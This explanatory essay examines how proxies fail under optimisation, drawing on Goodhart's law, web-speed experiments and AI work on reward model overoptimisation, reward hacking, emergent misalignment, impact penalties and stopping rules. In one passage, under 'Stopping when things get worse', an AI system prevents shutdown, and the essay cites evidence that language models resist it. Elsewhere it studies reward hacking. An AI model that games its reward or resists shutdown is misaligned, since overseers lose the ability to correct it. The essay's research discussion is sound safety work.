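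Revenue and searches are themselves proxies. Brutlag argues that, other things being equal, people who search more are more satisfied, but someone who can't find an answer may also search more. Bing therefore also tracks how long users take to reach a result from which they don't return for at least 30 seconds.

Once a company knows how much speed affects revenue, it can calculate what a feature would earn without the delay it adds. If a new feature slows Bing by 100 milliseconds and leaves revenue unchanged, the feature alone would have raised revenue by about 0.6%, enough to offset the loss from the delay. Kohavi and colleagues recommend this calculation for promising features whose first version is slow, assuming that the two effects add.

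They also found goods competing more directly, for users' clicks. Teams at several companies added a new module to a page, saw people clicking on it and concluded that users liked it. Often the clicks had just moved from other parts of the page. In one experiment with more than 10 million users, Bing removed some suggestions for related searches. People clicked elsewhere, and the share who clicked on nothing did not change detectably. To see this, a team has to measure clicks on the whole page, not just on its own module.

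### Measuring the size of the failure

These tests help to establish the cause of a failure, and other tools measure its size. One such measure is what Karwowski and colleagues call the normalised drop height. They rescale the true reward so that the worst possible behaviour scores 0 and the best scores 1, then calculate how far the score falls from its peak by the time the program has fully optimised the proxy. The runner's U can range from 0 to 40, so a fall from 30 to 20 is a drop of 0.25.

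The starting point matters a great deal for the strong claim, but the drop height leaves it out. The last column below shows the actual proxy loss, which is the difference between the start and the end, rescaled in the same way.

| Case | Drop from the peak | Loss from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Runner, 20 free hours | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Platform | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Neth's example from (3, 3) | 0.35 | 0.26 |
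| Neth's example from (2, 2) | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The runner and the people who start at (2, 2) have almost the same drop height, but the runner ends up worse off than before, while the others end up better off. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the path begins with a program that acts at random. This starting point is reasonable for a new program but poorly describes a school or hospital that has worked well for years.

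Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known curves of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They studied what happens when a language model learns from an imperfect prediction of human judgement. Paying people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on its scores, optimised a language model against one of these proxies, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

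They described how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour by a distance d, the square root of a standard statistical measure called the KL divergence. In one method, the model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best. The gold score, counted from its starting level, then roughly follows

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. This peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, so the break-even point is twice as far away as the turning point.

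Doubling the distance d can require far more answers. In best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is about log n − 1, where n is the number of answers sampled, and doubling d makes it four times as large. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 answers, it would return to its starting level only at about 50 billion. The formula describes the range Gao and colleagues tested and shouldn't be trusted that far beyond it, but it does suggest that this kind of selection can pass its best point without coming anywhere near the break-even point.

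For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(α − β log d) instead, which puts the break-even point at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Karwowski and colleagues summarise the results as showing a gentler decline for larger reward models and for those trained on more data. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found similar declines in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Performance sometimes began to fall before the model had seen all the training data once.

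Plotting any of these curves requires a way to observe the true goal, or at least a better stand-in for it. The curves also don't show what caused a decline. The runner's path has the same general shape, but a path can have that shape without any competition for resources.

*Correlated Proxies* (Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, 2025) defines reward hacking relative to a starting point, called the reference policy, which might be how people or an earlier program already behave. The proxy has to correlate positively with the true reward in the situations that arise under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did.

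This definition of reward hacking is Armstrong's strong claim with an explicit default, plus a requirement that the proxy looked sensible to begin with. Despite the name, it doesn't require anyone to cheat. In the second runner's four kinds of week, the correlation between running and U is 0.57, and U averages 18. Spending all 12 free hours of an average week on running would lower U to 12, which counts as reward hacking even if the runner meant well.

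A high correlation isn't reassuring if the reference policy never varied the omitted good. For Isnasene's runner, running and U had a correlation of 1, yet pursuing running still ended in a loss. We can use the definition to classify that result afterwards, but we could not have predicted it from the correlation alone.

### Comparing one version of a model with the next

Developers of language models have an advantage over the runner because they can keep an earlier version of a model and test it again, much as researchers went back to Rothamsted's stored grain. Yang and colleagues compared training stages this way, but they chose their sycophancy tests in advance. Developers also need a way to find changes that nobody thought to test for.

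One approach is to compare a model's internal activity before and after further training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied models that had been trained on narrow examples, such as faulty code, and had begun to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers broke down a model's activity into many recurring patterns and looked for those that had changed most after the training. They found patterns associated with morally dubious characters, and could make the harmful behaviour stronger or weaker by adjusting them.

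The company Goodfire proposed a simpler method in 2025 that exaggerates whatever an update changed. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the word's probability depends on that score. The method uses the scores

new + k(new − old),

where k sets the amount of exaggeration. If an update makes the odds of one word against another ten times higher, then k = 3 makes them a further thousand times higher. A rare fault that would appear once in 100,000 answers might then turn up in an ordinary sample. The exaggerated model can also produce faults that hardly ever occur in the real one, so someone has to check how common each fault is.

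Neither method determines whether a change is good or bad. An update could make a chatbot less candid or less verbose, and either change could stand out clearly. People would still have to decide whether the chatbot had lost something they valued, and then find out whether the improvement targeted in training had displaced it.

### When rare, large errors do the damage

A goal can also rise and then fall without a shared resource or an opponent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write a measure as the true goal plus an error, V = U + ξ, and study what happens when someone accepts only the highest scores. The result depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

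Suppose a fund scores research projects, half of them worth 1 and half worth 0. The error in the score is independent of a project's worth. It is always at least 1, and it exceeds any larger number t with probability 1/t². This distribution has a heavy tail, which means very large errors are unusually common.

| Lowest score accepted | Share of accepted projects that are worth 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 (every project) | 50% |
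| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 10 | 55% |

A modest threshold removes many worthless projects. Almost all the projects that pass a very high threshold have enormous errors, and these are nearly as likely to be worthless as valuable. The fund would do best with a threshold of 2, even though no project has taken anything from another.

If the error's tail thins out faster, the goal may just level off. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, a project's worth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the error has an exponential distribution. If the error averages 0.1, the accepted projects are worth about 0.9 on average once the threshold passes 1, and raising it further makes no difference. With normally distributed goals and errors, the measure loses its correlation with the goal among the top scores, but extremely slowly.

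For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about half the candidates could be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of about 0.99995.

In the example of the fund, strict selection brings the average worth of a project back to 50%, the same as choosing at random. The strong claim therefore fails if random choice was the default. The average can fall below that level only if the error depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* constructs such a case by making large errors more common among options with little value. The true goal averages 1 before selection, and in one version it falls to about 0.14 when the lowest accepted score is 10 and to less than 0.003 when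 it is 20.

Heavy tails aren't necessary for that kind of loss. For a normally distributed goal and error, the same paper shows that accepting only scores above some high level m gives an average goal of about

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. The paper assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which ensures that the goal rises with the measure. Competition for a resource can violate this assumption. In the runner's weeks without slack, U is 40 − x and the error, V − U, is 2x − 40. The error varies twice as widely as the goal and in the opposite direction, so a, b and c are in the ratio 1 : 4 : −2. The fraction is then −1, which is exactly the runner's loss for each added hour. The runner's hours aren't normally distributed, but the slope is the same because the goal is a linear function of the measure.

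Measuring again can often distinguish the two explanations. If a second panel scored the fund's top projects independently, many of their scores would fall sharply, because a freak error is unlikely to happen twice. A second watch would show the same hours for the runner, because the runner really did run them and the loss is in something other than running. This test works only if the second measurement has different errors, since two panels that both favour fashionable subjects would make the same mistake.

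Following the same people or projects over time also helps. Strict selection changes which projects the fund accepts but doesn't make any project worse, whereas the runner's own life changes as time with friends disappears.

Developers often limit how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that if the errors in the reward have heavy tails, a model can stay within such a limit, earn an extremely high reward and be no more useful than before. The reward models they examined seemed to have lighter tails, so this failure is possible but may not affect current reward models.

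### When something else caused the fall

All these comparisons become harder when other things are changing too. Neth points out that in the model, every change in the true goal results from pursuing the proxy. In real life, pursuing the proxy may do some good while hostile people or a natural disaster do more harm. Someone who sees only that life is getting worse could then give up a useful proxy.

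The runner could easily make this mistake. Going from 2 to 10 hours of running uses only idle time and should raise U from 22 to 30. If an unrelated illness lowers U by 10 points in the same month, U falls to 20. A runner who blames the extra exercise and returns to 2 hours will lower U further, to 12, until the illness ends.

The opposite mistake is just as possible, because an improvement elsewhere can hide a loss. Neth adds that outside events may stop a proxy from driving the omitted goods to their minimum levels, but thinks relying on this would be unwise. Such events could equally push people out of the range where the proxy used to work.

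Sometimes only the measurement has changed. In 2013, several teams at Bing saw people apparently clicking more and abandoning fewer searches. Bing had moved its pages to a new delivery network, which was faster but also recorded clicks more reliably. Kohavi and colleagues found that a large part of the apparent improvement came from better recording.

Kohavi and colleagues also question a well-known account of an experiment at Google. When Google showed some users 30 results per page instead of 10, traffic and revenue from those users fell by 20%. Marissa Mayer, then at Google, blamed the extra half-second the page took to load. Judging from Bing's slowdown experiments, half a second would cost only about 3% of revenue. In a Bing experiment with 20 results per page, adding one more advertisement made up for the lost revenue, even though it slowed the page further. They therefore suspect that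 the balance between advertisements and ordinary results mattered more than speed.

Random assignment deals with many of these problems, since an illness, a holiday or a new competitor should affect both groups alike. But it often isn't possible. The health service introduced its payments for family doctors everywhere at once, and there is only one runner. The runner could toss a coin each week to decide how much time to spend with friends, but the effects of a lonely week might last into the next one. Delays on a web page can have lasting effects too. Brutlag reports that after Google removed its 400-millisecond delay, the affected users still made 0.21% fewer searches than the others over the next five weeks. Using those weeks as the baseline would have underestimated the harm.

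## Can it be prevented without measuring everything?

People usually diagnose a failing proxy only after it has done harm. If they could work out in advance how far to trust it, they might avoid that harm without measuring everything they value. Armstrong and his commenters disagreed about how much of this people could do knowing only that proxies tend to fail.

### Is it useful to know that proxies fail?

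In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong imagines an agent that knows the proxy V and knows that the true goal U differs from it by an unknown amount W, so that U = V + W. If every possible W is as likely as its opposite, −W, the two cancel when the agent averages over them. The agent then does best to maximise V, just as if it had never learned that V was a proxy.

Now suppose the agent also knows that the strong claim is true of V, so that maximising V ends worse than the default policy π₀. Putting V + W in place of U in Armstrong's inequality and rearranging gives

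E(W | π₀) − E(W | π_V) > E(V | π_V) − E(V | π₀).

The right-hand side is how much the proxy rises when the agent maximises it, which can't be negative. If some W satisfies the inequality, −W doesn't, so the two no longer cancel. The agent should now maximise V plus the average of the Ws that remain possible, which generally leads it away from maximising V alone. Armstrong adds that a more powerful agent can rule out more Ws, because it can push V higher, which makes the right-hand side larger.

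The argument works very well for a runner who knows enough. Suppose the runner has 20 free hours and knows that the proxy omits time with friends, but doesn't know whether an hour with friends is good or bad. That hour is worth w, so W = wy. The week starts with U at 2 + 10w, and pursuing the proxy brings U to 20. If the runner learns only that this is a loss, then 20 < 2 + 10w, so w must be above 1.8. The runner should therefore spend all 20 hours with friends, which brings U to its maximum of 40.

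This runner already knew what the proxy omitted and how it affected U. One commenter replied that without such knowledge of W's structure, the restriction "is not going to do much." If W could be any function, an agent that learns 20 hours of running is bad has learned nothing about 19.9 hours. It could switch to 19.9 hours of running and six minutes with friends, for a U of 20.1. The commenter suggested assuming that every policy with too high a proxy score is worse than the default, but suspected this might be a complicated way of describing an agent that settles for a good enough score.

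Armstrong accepted that the restriction isn't enough to find the true goal without other information. He still thought that knowing a measure can fail in extreme circumstances was much better than nothing.

Isnasene objects that someone can know about Goodhart's law and still not know when to stop. The runner should stop at once if the week is already full, and should never stop if free time is unlimited or if an hour with friends is worth less than an hour of running. But the strong claim is false in both of the cases where the runner should never stop, so Armstrong's agent, which knows that the claim is true of its proxy, can rule them out. It still can't choose between stopping at once and stopping later without knowing how much slack there is.

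The disagreement is therefore largely about what the agent knows. Armstrong's agent knows that this proxy leads to a loss, but most people know only that proxies sometimes do, so Isnasene's objection fits their position better.

### Holding the omitted goods constant

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an optimiser that somehow leaves every omitted good at its starting level. If the proxy values the measured goods correctly, any increase in the proxy then raises the true goal by the same amount. The runner would fill the 8 idle hours and stop at 10 hours of running, with U at 30. This is safe, but U can't reach 40 because that would take more time with friends, which the rule forbids.

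The platform gives up less by following the rule. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6, revenue and engagement can each rise to 3.74, giving a U of 19.5, compared with a maximum of 20. A runner whose week has no slack would gain nothing from the rule but would avoid the loss.

It is hard to know what to hold constant because the omitted goods are, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say, presumably numerous and unknown. An unnoticed baseline may be easier to protect than to put a value on, because the runner can leave the 10 hours alone without knowing what they are worth. The runner could go through an ordinary week and list whatever has never changed. But the list would include many things of no value, and protecting them all would also prevent useful changes.

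### Changing the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. In their most successful method, people find the goods with the highest and lowest sensitivity, meaning value per unit of resource. The optimiser may trade only between those two, leaving the rest unchanged. People then check the sensitivities again and choose a new pair. On the platform, four rounds are enough to reach the best state.

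| Round | Goods traded | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue, diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| 2 | Engagement, well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| 3 | Revenue, engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The optimiser never pursues more than two goods at once, but people have to compare all four before every round. Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements this requires. They must measure each good and how the true goal responds to it, while keeping the other goods constant, including any they can't observe.

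The objection is decisive for a good that nobody can ever measure, but weaker for one that is expensive to measure. People can use a cheap proxy every day and run a proper comparison every few years, perhaps by varying the omitted good deliberately. They may not need exact values either. American dairy breeders improved their index by adding fertility, without first finding the ideal balance between fertility and milk. Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure.

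The timing of the reviews also matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee improvement from a proxy built on the most sensitive goods only if the optimiser moves slowly enough that the order of the sensitivities doesn't change between reviews. They also assume efficient optimisation. If the optimisation is inefficient, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the optimiser off immediately.

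Neth also considers doing without a proxy. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising some utility function, even if nobody could write that function down. One axiom is that a person who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. But the axioms don't restrict which outcomes get high utility, so a runner who always prefers the week with more running satisfies them.

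### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's most modest proposal, "chill optimization," requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. People pursue the best proxy they have until the true goal starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. A runner who adds an hour each week would notice the first fall at 11 hours of running, when U drops from 30 to 29. In a week with no slack, U would fall with the first added hour, so the method limits the loss but doesn't guarantee a gain.

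Neth warns that the effects may be delayed. If the runner feels each change four weeks late, running has reached 15 hours and U is down to 25 by the time the runner notices the first drop in U. With an eight-week delay, U has fallen to 21, below where it started. Adding hours more slowly would help. With the same eight-week delay, a runner who added an hour only every four weeks would notice the drop at 13 hours, with U at 27.

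People who notice the fall also need to be able to act on it. An institution may have legal reasons to continue, and an AI system may prevent people from switching it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks ensuring people can switch a system off is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation.

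Karwowski and colleagues devised a stopping rule that doesn't require anyone to observe the true reward during training. Someone instead has to supply θ, an upper limit on the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the true reward rise fastest. Training stops when

gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible gain.

The distance counts every change in the program's behaviour. The steepest possible gain is the most the proxy could rise per unit of distance if nothing limited it.

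For the runner, the steepest possible gain is 1 per unit of distance. While slack remains, an added hour of running changes nothing else, so the distance is also 1 and the rule allows it. Once the slack is gone, each added hour of running also removes an hour with friends. The distance is then √2, and the gain per unit of distance drops to about 0.71, the sine of 45 degrees. Any limit between 45 and 90 degrees therefore stops the runner at 10 hours, with U at 30.

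The true angle is the one whose tangent is w, or about 63 degrees when w is 2. By setting θ above 45 degrees, the runner admits that an hour with friends might be worth more than an hour of running, without having to know that it is.

But the rule works here only because the distance includes the change in time with friends. A runner who recorded only running would calculate a distance of 1 for every added hour and never stop. Karwowski and colleagues can calculate the distance in their small artificial worlds because they have a full description of how the program behaves. They acknowledge that estimates in larger settings may be resource-intensive and noisy.

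The rule prevented the true reward from dropping in all of the paper's experiments, but stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most would still rise. For example, if an hour with friends were worth only 0.5, a limit of 63 degrees would stop the runner with U at 15, although continuing would have raised it to 20.

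If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. A runner who set it at 40 degrees would continue to 20 hours of running. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which may be practical if the experts need to judge only a sample of behaviour.

### Learning about a good nobody has tracked

Stopping in time doesn't reveal what the proxy left out. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a way for an automated system to allow for such gaps. The system treats the reward its designers wrote down as evidence of what they wanted, on the assumption that they chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. If M is that environment, the probability that designers with the true goal U would write down the proxy V is proportional to

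exp(β × E[U | the system pursues V in M]),

where β is larger for designers who choose more reliably. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible U.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. Its designers never thought about lava, so their reward contains no reliable information about it. A robot that takes the reward literally may walk straight through lava, while one that plans cautiously across several goals the designers might have intended tends to go around.

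The runner chose to count running when time with friends was always 10 hours. That choice would have worked equally well for any value of w, so it is not evidence that w is zero. Suppose w could be anything from 0 to 3, and a cautious planner picks the week with the largest gain in the worst case. Ten hours of each activity gains 8 over the starting week whatever w is. Replacing an hour with friends with an hour of running could reduce that gain to 6, and the opposite swap could reduce it to 7. The planner therefore stays at 10 hours of each, where U is 30. This caution prevents the loss but also keeps U from reaching 40.

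The planner can be cautious about changing the amount of time spent with friends only if its description of the week includes that time. It would be equally cautious about changing other things that had never varied, including those that don't matter.

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues instead inferred people's goals from the state of their surroundings. By the time a robot arrives, people have usually spent years arranging those surroundings to suit themselves. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that they have been walking around it. Their algorithm considers how people with different goals would have behaved, and favours the goals that make the present state likely. In small simulated worlds, it could infer from a single state that the robot shouldn't break the vase. David Lindner and colleagues (2021) later extended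 the approach to simulated robots with more complex movements, and these robots could reproduce particular skills from a single example state.

With this approach, the fact that something has stayed the same can be evidence that someone is working to maintain it. Suppose a regular arrangement with friends has a 10% chance of lapsing each month if nobody makes an effort to keep it up, but only a 1% chance if somebody does. Its chance of surviving two years is about 8% without the effort and 79% with it. Its survival is therefore about ten times as likely if someone is making the effort, even though the runner's diary contains no information about what the time is worth.

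An arrangement is evidence of what people value only if it takes effort. The minerals in Broadbalk's wheat stayed level for about 120 years without anyone trying to preserve them, so their stability couldn't have shown that people valued them. If the algorithm assumed that people already use their time well, it might also wrongly infer from the runner's idle hours that neither running nor friends was worth another hour.

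### Penalising change in general

Impact penalties are meant for cases where nobody can list everything worth protecting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to heavily penalize an AI system for making the world differ from how it would have been without the system.

A simple penalty for the runner subtracts λ from the score for each hour by which either activity differs from the starting week. While slack remains, each added hour of running adds 1 to the score and subtracts λ. After that, the penalty is 2λ per hour, because time with friends changes too. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, the runner stops at 10 hours and U is 30. If λ is smaller, the runner continues to 20 hours and U falls to 20. If it is larger, the runner keeps to the starting week and U stays at 22. The runner doesn't need to know w, but has to choose λ and record both activities.

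The penalty also needs a state to compare with. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared several choices in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), using small simulated worlds:

- The starting state: this gives a system a reason to prevent changes that other people make. If a friend of the runner planned to move abroad, an automated assistant might try to stop them from leaving.
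- The state if the system had never acted: this removes that reason, but can encourage the system to undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would have fallen and broken, might collect the reward and then put the vase back.
- The state if the system did nothing at the present step: this avoids both problems, but the system has to predict delayed effects in order to count them.

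One approach measures change by how much harder it becomes to reach other states. Alexander Turner, the commenter from Armstrong's thread, and his colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in a system's ability to pursue a set of other goals. In small grid worlds, the method worked even when those goals were chosen at random. In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested it in SafeLife, a more complex game with patterns that an agent can easily disrupt. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue one randomly generated goal reduced side effects, and the agent still completed its tasks.

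Penalties on lost options are better suited to preventing an agent from breaking a vase than from dividing a week badly. A runner who spends all 20 free hours running this week can still spend 10 hours with friends next week, so few future states become harder to reach. The penalty would probably stay very small until the friendships began to lapse.

### Setting limits and adding measures

Organisations can protect an omitted good more directly by measuring it and enforcing a minimum, as Google did when it gave new features a latency budget. If the runner sets a minimum of f hours with friends, they end up with 20 − f hours of running and f hours with friends, so U = 20 + f. A minimum of 10 hours gives U = 30. The runner doesn't need to know w, but does have to count the hours with friends and suspect that they matter.

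People may also treat the minimum as a target. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes a similar problem with limits on airline crews' working hours. Airlines try to schedule staff as close to the limit as possible, and some crews may now work more than they did before anyone measured their hours. Similarly, a minimum of 3 hours with friends might make giving up the other 7 seem acceptable.

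Another option is to add the omitted good to the measure. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's measured results, then science, art and physical education count for nothing. Even a crude measure of what is missing can therefore help. On the platform, if the proxy counted diversity and well-being at only a quarter of their true weight, U would rise from 16 to 17.1 by the end of the pursuit instead of falling to 14.1.

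This isn't always enough, since the runner who pursued x + 0.5y still had no time for friends. A crude weight works on the platform because the last units of revenue and engagement take so much attention that even an undervalued alternative becomes worth pursuing.

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend keeping several measures separate rather than combining them into one score. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring, quality of work and client service. They report no results from the change, so the example only illustrates what a broader set of measures can look like.

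Extra measures can also use up the resource they are meant to protect. Manheim notes that testing more subjects takes time away from teaching and may encourage teaching to the test in all of them. Neth points out that even a large set of measures leaves out whatever nobody can measure.

Manheim recommends combining numbers with human judgement, as do Thomas and Uminsky. Thomas and Uminsky also recommend involving the people most affected, who may notice a loss that the metrics miss. In the office that rewarded closed cases, newcomers could have told managers that they were struggling, but not that earlier newcomers had received five hours of help a week. A retired employee might have told them that. Gathering such accounts takes time, and Manheim warns that peer ratings can reward people for currying favour.

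### Asking less of a measure

People can also keep the measure and pursue it less hard. Manheim suggests using a metric to set a standard instead of maximising it. For the runner with slack, any target up to 10 hours does no harm and any target below 18 leaves U above its starting value, but a runner with no slack has no such margin. Fixed targets can make people complacent, though. Manheim cites climate policies whose targets were so easy to meet that nobody had a reason to do more.

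He also suggests using metrics for diagnosis instead of reward. A manager could use performance figures to find people who are doing well and ask them to mentor those who are struggling. Flat pay fits this approach because it removes the reason to neglect unmeasured work while letting managers keep the figures. But a diagnostic measure can turn into a way of judging people. England's phonics check began as a way to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, and schools and teachers were soon judged by its results.

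The journal version of Manheim's paper, *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), separates choosing metrics that match the goal from preventing perverse effects and gaming. Secret or randomised metrics mainly address gaming, and they would not help a runner who chose the measure and pursued it honestly. It would be more useful for that runner to ask what the metrics don't capture, a question on Manheim's checklist for designers. He also recommends imagining in advance how a metric could fail and reviewing it regularly once it is in use.

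For competing goods, designers could ask specifically where the extra time, money or attention will come from. The runner could answer that the first 8 hours would come from idle time and the next 10 from time with friends, without knowing what friends are worth. Someone who doesn't know the answer could start by recording how they use the resource for a few weeks, which is often easier than measuring everything it produces.

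Manheim thinks it is best not to use a metric at all when good measurement would cost more than it is worth, or when the available measure would make things worse. He doesn't recommend this lightly, since people often neglect what they don't measure. He prefers to keep most metrics as feedback and remove the rewards attached to them.
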